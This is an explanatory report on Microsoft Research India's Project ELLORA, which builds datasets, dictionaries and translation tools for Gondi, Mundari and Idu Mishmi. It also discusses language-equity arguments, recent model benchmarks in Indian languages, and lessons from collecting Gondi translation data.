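# Project ELLORA: Microsoft Research India's work on low-resource languages

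## What Project ELLORA is and whom it works with

Project ELLORA (Enabling Low Resource Languages) is a programme of Microsoft Research India, the company's laboratory in Bengaluru. Its researchers build datasets and language tools together with communities whose languages have little or no digital presence. Most of the work concerns Gondi, from central India; Mundari, from the east; and Idu Mishmi, from Arunachal Pradesh in the far north-east. The tools include dictionaries, translation software and text-to-speech (software that reads text aloud). Such tools are ordinary for English or Hindi, but for these languages the hard part is first creating the data the tools learn from.

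People might question whether a technology company should lead a programme like this, rather than the communities themselves. They might also question whether anyone still needs small projects for single languages, now that companies train one model on hundreds of languages and the Indian state runs its own translation platform.

### What makes a language low-resource

Language technology mostly learns from examples. A translation model needs parallel sentences (sentences paired with their translations), speech recognition needs recordings with transcripts, and even a phone's autocorrect needs a word list. A low-resource language has too little digital text, speech or labelled data for the usual methods to work. In a 2024 episode of Microsoft Research's podcast *Ideas*, Kalika Bali, the linguist who leads ELLORA, stresses that a community can lack digital data and still have a rich language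 and culture.

The number of speakers is a poor guide to whether a language is low-resource. Gondi, Mundari and Idu Mishmi are all low-resource, although Gondi has more than 150 times as many speakers as Idu Mishmi. Estimates for Gondi range from two to three million speakers; Bali uses the higher figure and points out that Welsh has fewer. Mundari has about one million speakers and Idu Mishmi fewer than 12,000.

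Bali attributes the shortage of data to the social and economic marginalisation that most of these communities face. Schooling is one way this happens. Mundari has a written script, but the community worries that schools teach only prominent languages such as Bengali, Hindi and Odia, according to Microsoft's January 2023 feature *Microsoft Research project helps languages survive — and thrive*. Meenakshi Munda, an anthropologist in Ranchi who belongs to the community, learnt Mundari very late in life. Official status also matters. The Indian Constitution recognises 22 major languages, which do not include ELLORA's three. Other Indian dataset projects, such as AI4Bharat, concentrate on those 22, according to Analytics India Magazine's *How Microsoft is Helping Preserve Vulnerable Indic Languages with AI*.

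Gondi's size is also a little misleading. *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (2020), a case study of the Gondi work, reports that speakers are spread over six states and that each state's dominant language has influenced the local dialect so much that people from different regions find it hard to understand one another. Collecting Gondi data is therefore like collecting data for several smaller languages, with no single large pool to draw on.

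Idu Mishmi had a more basic problem in that it was hard to type. Its official Latin-based script, the Idu Azobra, dates only from 2018 and uses letters such as the schwa (ə) that most keyboards lack. The first phone keyboard for it came out in December 2025, according to its developer, Kakolu Ramarao (2026), in *Keyboards for the Endangered Idu Mishmi Language*. People who cannot type their language produce little digital text in it, however much they speak it. Recorded speech is also scarce. *Capturing the language landscape for an inclusive digital India*, from the Indian Institute of Science, describes the institute's national speech collection, Vaani. It lists about 9 hours of Idu Mishmi and 476 hours of Hindi from one state, and 1,384 hours of Telugu from another.

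*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which Bali co-wrote, sorted the world's languages into six classes by how many resources they have.

### History, aims and people

Microsoft says it launched ELLORA in 2015, but that date comes from a later company account, and the project's web page dates only from November 2019. Bali told Bharat Express, in *Microsoft Research India Is Developing Tools To Help Preserve Rapidly Disappearing Languages*, that the project began when the laboratory was looking for more data and better techniques for Indian languages in general. The first task was to list what already existed for each language, from printed literature to anything online.

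In December 2019 Bali and three colleagues, Monojit Choudhury, Sunayana Sitaram and Vivek Seshadri, described the programme at a UNESCO conference on language technology. In their paper, *ELLORA: Enabling Low Resource Languages with Technology* (2019), they say that over 5,000 languages have no resources for building technology, and they aim to help speakers of these languages "around the globe". The programme's work on three languages in one country covers a small part of that aim.

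The stated goal, on the project page, Microsoft Research's *ELLORA* (2019), is to benefit underserved communities by creating economic opportunities, building technological skills, enhancing education and preserving local languages and cultures. The work has three strands:

- **Data.** New ways of designing and collecting datasets, for instance by turning the task into a game or by crowdsourcing it.
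- **Language technology systems.** Techniques that work with little data, and the speech and text systems that researchers build with them. One example is interactive neural machine translation (INMT), a tool that suggests words to a human translator as they type.
- **Applications.** Deployments "at scale" that make a difference to the community.

The last strand is by far the most demanding, since a dataset or working model can exist without anyone in the community using it.

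Bali came to the project through phonetics. She taught linguistics in Fiji, worked for a Belgian speech company that wanted to start working on Indian languages, and joined Microsoft Research in about 2006. Early on, she recalls, people advised her to work on German instead of Hindi, and nobody would publish a paper only on Indian or low-resource languages. She and Choudhury devised a four-step procedure: discover, design, develop and deploy. Researchers first find out what a community needs, then design the tool with its members, then release early versions, let them fail and improve them. Seshadri started Karya, a platform that pays people, many of them on low incomes, for small digital tasks such as recording speech. Karya began as a Microsoft Research project and is now a separate organisation.

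Outside partners did a good deal of the work, and their roles differ from language to language.

| Language | Partner | What the partner contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Gondi | CGNet Swara, a portal where Gondi speakers report local news by phone | Contact with speakers; joint work on Hindi–Gondi translation and on Adivasi Radio, a hub for news, videos and books |
| Gondi | IIIT Naya Raipur, a technical institute | Joint work on Adivasi Radio |
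| Gondi | Pratham Books, a children's publisher | Children's stories for translation into Gondi |
| Mundari | IIT Kharagpur, a technical university | A study of the community's needs, begun in 2018; leadership of the translation from Hindi |
| Mundari | Karya | The phone app on which speakers recorded sentences |
| Mundari | GIZ, the German development agency | Money for the text-to-speech model |
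| Idu Mishmi | Community members | The request for a dictionary, and work on it with a Microsoft intern |

Accounts of Pratham Books' role differ. The Indian Express, in *How Microsoft's Project ELLORA is helping small languages like Gondi, Mundari* (2023), links the publisher to the Idu Mishmi dictionary but not to Gondi. IIIT Naya Raipur has joined the consortium behind Adi Vaani, the Indian government's translation platform for tribal languages, which covers Gondi and Mundari, as IANS reports in *AI-powered 'Adi Vaani' bridging digital divide for tribal communities* (2026).

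### The Idu Mishmi dictionary

Idu Mishmi is the smallest of the three languages and the most clearly endangered. Its speakers live mostly in the Dibang Valley and Lower Dibang Valley districts, and its two main dialects are Midu and Mithu. Hindi and English carry more prestige, and in most homes Idu Mishmi is no longer the main language.

The Microsoft researchers came to the community with the usual list of technologies, including machine translation and speech recognition. Bali remembers the community answering, "what we really want is a mobile digital dictionary!" They wanted one because the government of Arunachal Pradesh had allowed primary schools to teach Idu Mishmi, she told Analytics India Magazine in about early 2023, "but there is no content to teach from." She also said that the communities had come to Microsoft for help.

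"No content" was a little too strong. The Deccan Herald reported that community organisations had already written textbooks in eight of the state's languages, including Idu, and that the state's education council had checked them. The chief minister released the books on a Teachers' Day, according to Felix Anthony of Matters India. But they were for the upper primary classes, VI to VIII, where Idu Mishmi is an optional third language, so Bali's complaint holds up better for younger children.

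The Arunachal Times reported, apparently in December 2020, that the Idu Mishmi Cultural and Literary Society, the community's main body for language matters, had also launched its own offline dictionary app with just under a thousand words. Akhilesh KR, a language researcher who is almost certainly the Kakolu Ramarao of the keyboard paper, built it through VANI, a non-profit he founded to make digital tools for the languages of north-east India. Microsoft's intern on the Idu Mishmi work, the phonetician Pamir Gogoi, is a co-founder of VANI, according to Living Tongues' *Welcome to our new Researcher in Phonetics, Dr. Pamir Gogoi!* Bali gives no date for the conversation about the dictionary, so it is unclear whether the community was asking for a first app or a better one.

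Microsoft set out to build a software framework that communities can fill with their own words, as well as a finished Idu Mishmi dictionary. Bali said that the team would release the framework as open source, and that other communities in Arunachal Pradesh, and some in Bengal, were also interested in making dictionaries. Reusing the work for other languages is sensible but harder than it sounds. In Idu Mishmi, accents mark tone and can be the only difference between two words, but Kakolu Ramarao found that Android's built-in dictionary engine removes them when matching words. Anyone compiling a digital dictionary also has to decide how to handle compound words and differences between dialects.

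Microsoft wrote in January 2023 that the dictionary "will be used in schools", but there is no public evidence that it ever was, or that Microsoft released the framework. The most telling source is a paper by Kakolu Ramarao, who worked with the community's own language society. He discusses school teaching at some length, and he needs a word list because his keyboard cannot yet predict or correct Idu Mishmi words. A digital dictionary from Microsoft would have been an obvious choice, but he never mentions one. He plans to adapt a dictionary of about 3,500 entries that the linguist Roger Blench and two Idu Mishmi co-authors, Mite Lingi and Hindu Meme, completed in 2018. Some school may still have a copy of Microsoft's version that nobody has written about.

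Teaching material has also come from other sources. Two government bodies produced the Central Institute of Indian Languages' *Idu Mishmi Primer* for pre-school children and adult learners. In May 2024 a local language centre gave picture glossaries of verbs, numerals and animals to a school and to education officials in the town of Roing, according to the Eastern Sentinel (2024). Community leaders now use the new phone keyboard to train teachers, though by early 2026 it had been installed only about 100 times. Most people who can write the script are still community leaders and teachers, and any dictionary in that script would have had the same few readers at first.

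### Where the project stands now

Microsoft Research lists ELLORA as an active project and last changed its page on 16 January 2025. The page names two researchers, Bali and Sitaram, and links to nine publications, apparently with none added since about March 2021. The only tool on offer is *MunTTS*, the synthetic voice for Mundari. The project's *News & features* list has two items, both from early 2023.

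No papers, software releases or news seem to have appeared under the ELLORA name in 2025 or 2026. There are also no announcements of people joining or leaving in those years, though the original group had already broken up. By 2024, Bali was calling Choudhury an "ex-colleague" and Karya had become independent. Sitaram still publishes with Microsoft and co-wrote a Microsoft Research report dated December 2025. Bali spoke in 2023 of plans to take on more languages, but there is no sign of a fourth language.

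An out-of-date web page is weak evidence by itself, since research groups often neglect their pages, but Bali's own profile supports the same conclusion. She says in *Kalika Bali* that she currently works on Project VeLLM (UniVersal Empowerment with Large Language Models), and she does not mention ELLORA. Microsoft seems to have stopped adding to ELLORA without ever closing it. VeLLM also focuses on low-resource languages, but its team starts with a large general model of the GPT kind, adds tools that adapt its output to different languages, and builds applications on top. The first application helps Indian teachers write lesson plans.

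## The argument for language equity in AI

Language equity is the aim that people should not get worse technology, or none, because of the language they speak. Bali told Microsoft that if AI can do wonderful things for English speakers, it should do them for everyone else too. In papers published between 2019 and 2021, she and her colleagues argued that people increasingly need technology to get information, use services and claim their rights, but that the technology needs data most languages lack. They argued that the gap will widen if nobody acts, and that fairness means putting the worst-served speakers first. The papers predate today's general-purpose chatbots, so they are a poor guide to how well current models work.

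### Why missing data matters

*Unsung Challenges of Building and Deploying Language Technologies* (Joshi, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) starts by arguing that people who don't receive information in a language they understand may miss advice on farming, health and the weather, and may never learn their rights as citizens. India publishes its Constitution and similar official documents in the 22 recognised languages, which do not include any of ELLORA's three. The paper also cites a 2014 United Nations survey that listed language among the main obstacles to bringing vulnerable groups online.

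In 2019 there was little evidence that language itself was the barrier, since speakers of low-resource languages are often also poor and badly connected. Microsoft's 2025 *AI Diffusion Report* has since provided better evidence. According to the report, fewer people use AI where local languages have less digital content, even after adjusting for income and connectivity. This is only a correlation, and schooling might explain part of it.

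Joshi, Barnes and colleagues also rated how well tools worked for different languages, based on their own experience. For low-resource languages, they rated spell checkers as usable but machine translation and text-to-speech as too rudimentary to be practical, and they listed no speech recognition. They thought even languages with no resources had usable fonts and keyboards, which overstated what was available for Idu Mishmi.

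### Six classes of languages

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* provides the best-known evidence on data, sorting 2,485 languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled data each has. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds language technology.) Labelled data has human annotations or translations attached, while unlabelled data is plain text. Joshi, Santy and colleagues measured labelled data by the number of datasets in two large catalogues, and unlabelled data by the number of Wikipedia pages.

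| Class | Data | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "Left-Behinds" | Almost none of either kind | Gondi, Mundari, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1, "Scraping-Bys" | Some plain text, almost nothing labelled | Bhojpuri, Cherokee | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, "Hopefuls" | A small set of labelled data | Konkani, Zulu | 19 | 300 million |
| 3, "Rising Stars" | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | Tamil, Indonesian | 28 | 1.1 billion |
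| 4, "Underdogs" | Plenty of plain text, less labelled data | Hindi, Russian | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, "Winners" | Plenty of both | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The classes for Gondi and Mundari come from the slides for Joshi, Santy and colleagues' conference talk. The boundaries between classes are a little imprecise, as Bengali is in class 3 in the paper and class 4 in the slides. The measure is also crude, because it counts every dataset as one, whatever its size, and excludes data outside the two catalogues and Wikipedia. ELLORA could therefore collect a great deal of Gondi data without moving the language out of class 0.

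The authors expected the gap to widen. Neural methods need more data than older ones, so each advance mostly helps the languages that already have it. Models trained on plain text in many languages need fewer labels, which helps class 3 languages but not those with almost no text. Speakers may also switch to languages that technology serves well. The prediction that the gap will widen is the least secure part of the argument, because the six classes show the gap at only one point in time.

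"The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World" describes helping class 0 languages, those with almost no digital data, to catch up as a "probably impossible effort". Two of its authors, Bali and Choudhury, were already trying to do this with Gondi and Mundari.

Low-resource languages may benefit from transfer, where a model learns a task in one language and applies it in another. "The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World" reports that 549 of 1,139 recorded grammatical traits occur in languages in classes 0 to 2 but never in the better-resourced classes 3 to 5, so a model trained only on the latter has no examples of them. Amharic has nine such traits, while its better-resourced relative Arabic has none. In a test of matching English sentences with their translations, a multilingual system had an error rate of 61% for Amharic and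 8% for Arabic. But Amharic also has much less data, which could explain the difference just as well as grammar.

Microsoft's 2023 feature on ELLORA used similar figures, but loosely. It said that 88 percent of the world's languages lack enough of an internet presence, and that 1.2 billion people, "20 percent of the world's population", cannot use their language to navigate the digital world. The 88 percent matches class 0, but it is a share of the 2,485 languages in the study, not of the world's 7,000 or so. The real share is probably higher, since languages missing from the study are unlikely to have more data. The number of people is less accurate. Joshi, Santy and colleagues give 1.0 billion speakers for class 0 in their table, although Microsoft may have used an earlier version. Also, 1.2 billion people would be about 15 percent of the world's population, not 20 percent.

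### What researchers publish on

Conferences matter because they can attract money and attention to a technology. Joshi, Santy and colleagues counted the languages mentioned in papers from 11 conferences, workshops and journals. To measure how evenly a conference's papers covered different languages, they used entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each language's share of the mentions. Entropy is zero if every paper mentions the same single language, and it rises as mentions spread over more languages. Entropy rose sharply in the 2010s at several major conferences, including ACL, the leading one in the field.

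The study also ranked languages by how often papers mentioned them. At ACL, the average rank, calculated to give extra weight to the best-placed languages, was 3 for class 5 and 725 for class 0. The study describes LREC, a conference on language resources, as more inclusive across all classes. Its figures support this for class 1, where the average rank was 261 at LREC and 372 at ACL, but not for class 0, where LREC's average was worse than ACL's, at 811.

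Some neglected languages had small groups of researchers devoted to them, as Gondi had with ELLORA, but others, such as Igbo and Javanese, had millions of speakers and hardly any such support. The authors wanted conferences to ask on submission and review forms whether a method works for a range of languages. They worried that special tracks for low-resource languages could marginalise those languages further. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, found that the field's gains in diversity had come mostly in topics such as fairness and ethics, and much less in its core areas.

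### Putting the worst-served first

Deciding whom to help first takes more than evidence that data is unequal. In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) consider a small, practical version of this problem, which is how an engineer should choose between two multilingual models. If one is at least as good in every language, the choice is easy. Otherwise, researchers usually choose the model with the higher average score, often without saying why. Choudhury and Deshpande prefer a rule they take from the philosopher John Rawls, which is to choose the model with the higher score in its worst language.

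Here is an invented example with three languages.

| | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 | Mean | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Model B | 76 | 70 | 58 | 68 | 58 |

Model A has the higher average score, but model B is better if priority goes to the worst-off. This priority rule differs from strict equality. A third model that scored 50 in every language would be perfectly equal, but B would still be better under the priority rule because its lowest score is 58.

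The paper also has an argument for people who care only about total benefit. If nobody knows how much each language will be used, a cautious engineer could judge each model by its worst case, in which everybody speaks the model's weakest language. A then delivers 40 and B delivers 58, so caution leads to B, the same choice as fairness.

The rule can change which model is chosen. On one set of tests for labelling parts of speech, XLM-R averaged 72.6 and MMTE averaged 72.3, but XLM-R scored only 15.9 on its worst language, compared with 43.1 for MMTE. Giving up 0.3 points on average to avoid such a low score seems an easy decision, provided that the test for the weakest language is reliable. Choudhury and Deshpande advise checking such outliers first.

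Using the rule to justify ELLORA raises two problems. The rule only protects languages that somebody tests, so if nobody tests a model in Gondi, it can fail completely in that language without its worst score changing. The rule also treats each language as one unit, which gives Idu Mishmi's 12,000 speakers the same weight as the hundreds of millions who speak Hindi. This does little harm when choosing between finished models, but a funder who applied the rule strictly would give the money to the languages with the least data, however few people benefited. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (Mukhija, Choudhury and Bali, 2021) suggests the rule for investment decisions too, though it accepts that other principles may suit other situations. A milder version, which gives badly served speakers extra weight but not absolute priority, is easier to defend and is enough to justify ELLORA.

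### When speakers prefer another language

The argument also depends on people wanting technology in their own language. Many have good economic reasons to prefer the majority language, which may lead to better jobs. Some Gondi users, for example, preferred content in Hindi. Mukhija and colleagues say that pushing a minority-language tool on people with this preference would be futile and "overreaching".

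This limits the argument for equity but does not refute it. People cannot choose a good Gondi tool if none exists, and their preference for Hindi may partly reflect how much more is available online in Hindi. The aim should be to give speakers a usable tool that they are free to turn down.

Mukhija and colleagues propose using survey methods from economics to find out what people want. The simplest is to ask how much someone would pay for one feature, such as voice input in a search app. Another is to describe several products, with their features and prices, and ask people to rate, rank or choose between them. One example compares a $100 spell checker in the person's own language with a $30 voice search in English. Because these differ in language, price and type of tool, researchers need answers to many varied comparisons to work out what matters.

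In a standard model of such choices, the probability of picking option *j* is exp(*V*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*V*ₖ), where *V* is the combined value of an option's features, minus the effect of its price. Researchers estimate how much each feature adds to *V*. If, hypothetically, using their own language adds 0.6 and every 100 rupees of price subtracts 0.2, people value using their own language at 300 rupees.

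The authors are frank about the problems:

- The questions are hypothetical, and people may ignore what they can afford.
- Yes-or-no questions tend to inflate the results, possibly because people like to say yes.
- People asked to rank a long list get tired and order the last few items at random.
- Those who have never used a technology may expect too much of it or too little. The authors suggest explaining it to them first.

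Willingness to pay also depends on having money. A poor family might badly need a tool and still offer very little for it, so a ranking by price could put the worst-off last. Mukhija and colleagues proposed these methods but did not run a survey themselves. For Idu Mishmi, a conversation was enough to learn that people wanted a dictionary. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a later Indian project, Samiksha, in which users and civil society groups helped decide how to test health chatbots and score their answers.

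### How recent models perform in Indian languages

General-purpose models have improved greatly since these papers. *IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 13,207 multiple-choice questions in 11 languages, plus a set that mixed Sanskrit and English. The questions came from a national exam for PhD admission and university teaching posts. Each had four answer choices, so guessing would score about 25%. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 58%, followed by GPT-5 with 45%.

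| Language | Speakers (millions) | Words in a large web collection (millions) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 99.1 | 1,541.2 | 55.7 | 48.4 |
| Odia | 42.6 | 333.8 | 64.5 | 48.7 |
| Maithili | 14.3 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 43.4 |
| Santali | 7.7 | 0.8 | 52.9 | 40.4 |
| Bodo | 1.5 | 0.8 | 48.1 | 31.6 |

Marathi has almost 2,000 times as much web text as Santali, a language in the same branch as Mundari, yet Gemini scored only three points higher in Marathi. However, each language had its own exam questions, and some exams may have been harder than others. There was also no English version for comparison. The models date from 2025 and answered without reasoning step by step, so newer models may well do better.

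*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) compares languages more fairly by using the same 3,471 questions about India in English and, through machine translation, in 19 Indian languages. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored 62.2% in English, 66.9% in Hindi and 56.9% in Tamil. Sarvam 30B, a model trained specially on Indian languages, did worse in Hindi than in English in all nine subjects. The gap is more regular for questions about pictures. In *HinTel-AlignBench* (2025), models averaged 8.3 points lower in Hindi than in English. For the larger languages, the gap now depends a good deal on the model and the task.

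India has no common standard for such tests, as *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out. Some of the people who worked on IndicParam also have ties to BharatGen, which develops its own models.

None of these tests includes Gondi, Mundari or Idu Mishmi. Singh and Kumar (2025) did test translation for Gondi and Mundari in *AdiBhashaa*, using 20,000 sentence pairs with Hindi for each language, but they report patterns and no scores. General-purpose models given a few examples did fairly well, but usually worse than translation models further trained on the new sentences. The test sentences came from the same collection as the training sentences, which probably helped the further-trained models. Systems were also worse at translating into Gondi and Mundari than out of them, though translation into these languages is what would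 give their speakers more to read.

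## Who should lead: the evidence from Gondi

People who accept the argument for language equity can still disagree about who should decide what gets built. Steven Bird, who works on language technology at Charles Darwin University in northern Australia, thinks the speakers should, and that outsiders often do harm when they try to help. The Gondi work is a good test of his view because the researchers published what they collected, how much of it they threw away, and their own doubts about whether they had exploited people.

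### Bird's objection

Bird (2020) argues in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* that Indigenous languages are often in danger because of oppression. In Australia, for example, children were punished for speaking Aboriginal languages. Collecting data is unlikely to repair this damage, because a lack of data didn't cause it. Bird finds little evidence that 25 years of documenting endangered languages has done much to save them.

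Bird also thinks collecting data can make things worse. For many Indigenous people, a language is tied to a place, to family and to the elders who have authority over knowledge. Technologists who want clean recordings and parallel sentences strip all of this away and leave speakers with tedious work such as transcription. Bird says this alienates speakers and risks repeating the loss of control that first endangered the language. He wants outsiders to support a plan that the community "has already settled on", a phrase he takes from Patsy Ngalu Bedford and Siobhan Casson. If people would rather let their language go, he thinks that is also their decision.

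Bird includes himself in the criticism. He helped create Aikuma, a phone app for recording endangered languages, which later inspired one of the Gondi team's apps.

In *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, Bird (2022) objects even to calling small, mainly spoken languages "under-resourced", because this defines them by what they lack. His examples of this attitude include a 2019 paper by Bali's team, which describes bringing "disruptive language technologies" to marginalised communities. He also quotes a report from Canada that Indigenous communities other than the Inuit had shown little interest in machine translation between their languages and English or French.

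Bird's most practical proposal, made in the 2020 paper and developed in *Must NLP be Extractive?* (Bird, 2024), is to build translation and speech recognition for contact languages, such as regional forms of English. He estimates that about 500 languages are supported by institutions such as formal schooling, while some 6,500 are mainly spoken, and speakers of these usually use a contact language with outsiders. For many Gonds, the proposal would mean better tools for local varieties of Hindi, Marathi or Telugu. But it would not help Gonds who speak only Gondi, who need such tools most.

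Gondi also differs from the languages Bird knows best. He works with speakers of Kunwinjku, who number about 2,000, whereas Gondi has millions. He accepts ordinary language technology for languages whose speakers want a standard written form, so how far his objection applies to Gondi depends partly on whether Gonds want one.

### What the team thought deployment needs

Bali's team asked a more practical question about why people take up some tools and ignore others. Joshi, Barnes and colleagues (2019) looked at phone and text-message services in rural India and Bangladesh. They concluded that the successful ones started with a small group inside the community, engaged closely with its members, and gave people a strong incentive to take part.

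The most useful case is Mobile Vaani, an Indian voice service. When it first launched in 2011, employees of partner organisations recruited users and told them what the service was for. This raised expectations it couldn't meet, and growth was slow. The organisers then relaunched it with trained, paid volunteers from the communities and let people find their own uses for it. It became popular during a teachers' strike, when people used it to air their grievances.

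The evidence for the three conditions is a little thin, because Joshi, Barnes and colleagues mostly chose services that had succeeded. They also don't really answer Bird. They treat engagement as a way of getting people to use a tool, while Bird wants people to decide first whether they want it.

### The dictionary

CGNet Swara, the phone news portal, started the Gondi dictionary before Microsoft's researchers were involved. From 2014 it held seven workshops to compile a thesaurus of the words speakers use in six states, including as many as eight words for water. At an eighth workshop, in 2018, more than 80 people turned the thesaurus into a standard dictionary of 3,500 words, later released as an Android app. In 1994, a linguist had found seven mutually unintelligible dialects and recommended separate teaching materials for each region. But CGNet Swara reported an overwhelming consensus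 among participants that Gondi should remain one language.

CGNet Swara hoped the app would help teachers who knew no Gondi communicate with children who spoke only Gondi. The standard dictionary was badly suited to this because a child might know only the local word for water, and the dictionary might contain a different one. The 2022 version of *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* admits that the result was "everyone's language that became nobody's language", and that a thesaurus, which the workshops had already made, might have worked better.

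The researchers found the dictionary more useful for training their translation model, where it raised the BLEU score by only 0.6 points.

### The children's books

Later in the project, 20 Gonds from three states spent ten days translating 230 children's books, about 8,000 sentences, from Hindi. CGNet Swara, Pratham Books and the researchers ran the workshop in 2018. They covered the translators' food, travel and lodging but did not pay them for the work.

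The volunteers worked in teams of four or five. Bilingual members explained the Hindi, people who spoke only Gondi helped find the right words, and the more educated members wrote or typed the translation. (An earlier version of the study, from 2020, describes all 20 volunteers as bilingual.) The teams argued a lot over which Gondi words to use. Pratham Books put the stories online, and primary schools in Gondi-speaking parts of Chhattisgarh received printed copies. The organisers also tried to persuade the state government to add the stories to the curriculum.

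### Translating from home

Many of the volunteers wanted to carry on at home, so the team built Adivasi Radio, an app that shows users Hindi words and sentences to translate into Gondi. In its first month, seven people produced 601 translations, and one of them did 493, according to the 2020 version of *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language*. Between March and June 2020, 164 people translated 17,756 sentences. Six contributors, most of them CGNet Swara staff, did the majority.

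The team could use only 10,105 of these sentences, or 57%. The rest included skipped sentences, gibberish and Hindi spelt out instead of translated. The team improved the app as people used it, letting translators with poor connections download sentences and work offline. Translators also asked for a way to correct earlier answers and a button to skip sentences they were unsure of, though people then used the button to avoid long ones.

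Some people had no room on their phones for another app, so the team moved to WhatsApp. In February 2021 it also started paying for each sentence. Careful translators sometimes spent more than ten minutes on one sentence and asked their neighbours for the right word. When they saw others earn more by quickly sending in poor translations, they stopped contributing. The team discarded nearly 12,000 paid sentences and went back to unpaid work.

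Paid work can be accurate. In an earlier test described by Joshi, Barnes and colleagues, paid workers in rural India typed up handwritten Hindi and Marathi documents with 96.7% accuracy. But copying has a right answer that is fairly easy to check, whereas few people could check a Gondi translation, and the Gondi team had no strict checks or penalties. The team now recommends paying a fixed salary or making translation part of the job for a partner's staff.

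Between May and September 2021, 55 volunteers and staff sent in 37,173 sentences by WhatsApp. Only about 32% of them, just under 12,000, were usable, mainly because many people wrote Gondi in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Six people again contributed nearly half. CGNet Swara staff did most of the work after payments stopped, so the volunteer effort depended heavily on salaried people.

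### How good the translations were

Three Gondi speakers, from Maharashtra, Madhya Pradesh and Chhattisgarh, rated samples from each channel. The ratings are Direct Assessment scores, from 0 to 100.

| Channel | Translators | Sentences collected | Usable | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book workshop | 20 | About 8,000 | Not given | 65.4 |
| Adivasi Radio | 164 | 17,756 | 10,105 | 58.6 |
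| WhatsApp | 55 | 37,173 | Just under 12,000 | 36.5 |

A different pair of raters scored each channel, and each rater scored only 30 sentences, so one strict rater or an unfamiliar dialect could shift the averages. The gap between the books and the app may be partly chance. The drop to WhatsApp is too large to explain that way, and the raters complained that the WhatsApp sentences were full of words from other languages, including Marathi.

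The researchers conclude that volunteers can produce better data because they care about the language. But the WhatsApp sentences in the final collection, which were by far the worst, apparently also came from unpaid volunteers and staff. Working together in a room, with help and supervision, probably mattered more than working without pay.

### The translation model

After filtering, the team had 26,240 sentence pairs, which it used to fine-tune (continue training) mT5, a multilingual model from Google. The small version scored 30.9 BLEU translating from Gondi into Hindi but only 14.3 from Hindi into Gondi. A larger version scored 15.6 into Gondi.

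mT5 had read a lot of Hindi before this training and no Gondi at all, so it could already write Hindi sentences. It also splits text into pieces using a vocabulary that was built without Gondi, and sometimes it gave Gondi words a Hindi form. BLEU scores for two different output languages aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this size is hard to dismiss.

The three raters gave the translations into Gondi an average of 63.2. They found the meaning mostly right but the punctuation poor, and they noticed Hindi words and inconsistent spelling. They couldn't identify some words, possibly because those came from another dialect. The training sentences mixed at least three dialects and nobody had recorded which dialect each sentence was in, so the model's output didn't fully suit speakers of any of them. Bird would say that it's normal for a language to have dialects and that the problem is tools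 designed for a single standard form. The team suggests checking for dialect while collecting the data.

Many Gondi speakers have weak internet connections, so the team also compressed the model to run offline on cheap phones. The compressed version is 400 MB, at most a third of the original size, and its score for translating into Gondi fell only slightly, to 13.8.

### How INMT and INMT-Lite suggest words

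A mediocre translation model can still be useful if it helps a person translate faster. This is the idea behind INMT, the interactive translation tool that Santy, Dandapat and colleagues (2019), in *INMT*, first built for English and five large Indian languages. It works as follows:

1. The model translates the whole sentence and shows this draft in grey.
2. The translator accepts words from the draft, picks from up to five short suggestions for what comes next, or types something else.
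3. If the translator departs from the draft, the model works out a new ending that follows from what the person has written.
4. If the translator has typed only part of a word, the system favours words that begin with those letters or are spelt similarly.

INMT predicts each word from the source sentence and the words the translator has already accepted or typed, whereas an ordinary translation model uses the source sentence and its own previous output. The probability of the next word in INMT is *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*′₁, …, *y*′ₜ₋₁, *x*), where *x* is the source sentence and the *y*′ terms are the translator's words.

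In one example, the model's draft translation of a Hindi sentence begins with "Similarly". The translator prefers "In the", and the draft changes to "In the same way, knowledge of knowledge is essential for mental health". The translator accepts the first part and then chooses "is essential for", which removes the repetition. This takes 10 keystrokes, instead of the 60 needed to type the whole sentence. Santy and colleagues estimated a saving of about 30% across the five languages, but their simulation counted the fewest keystrokes possible, so real translators would probably save less. Even their smallest training set, for Telugu, was about four times the size of the Gondi collection.

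INMT-Lite is the offline phone version. The compressed model translates the Hindi sentence, and the app shows words from its output as options. The translator uses the ones that help and types the rest. In the Gondi test, the same three raters translated 150 sentences this way. On average, they used 3.66 of the 5.56 words offered per sentence, or about two-thirds, although they described only about half the suggestions as accurate and useful. The count may be too low, because they often preferred to type a suggested word rather than tap it.

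The result is encouraging for such a weak model, but it doesn't show that INMT-Lite saves time or improves translations. Showing either would require a comparison with the same people translating without suggestions.

Microsoft hoped to create a cycle in which sentences collected through Karya would train the first Gondi models, and a translation tool would then help people produce more. The idea for the tool came from CGNet Swara and an educational institution, which wanted to translate school books and news faster. The researchers acknowledge that the idea did not come directly from the Gond community.

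### The election phone line

The team also adapted Learn2Earn, a Microsoft Research phone quiz, for a by-election in Dantewada, a rural district of Chhattisgarh. Callers did not need a smartphone or the ability to read. They heard information in Gondi about voting and answered multiple-choice questions. Those who got everything right earned mobile credit and could earn more by referring others.

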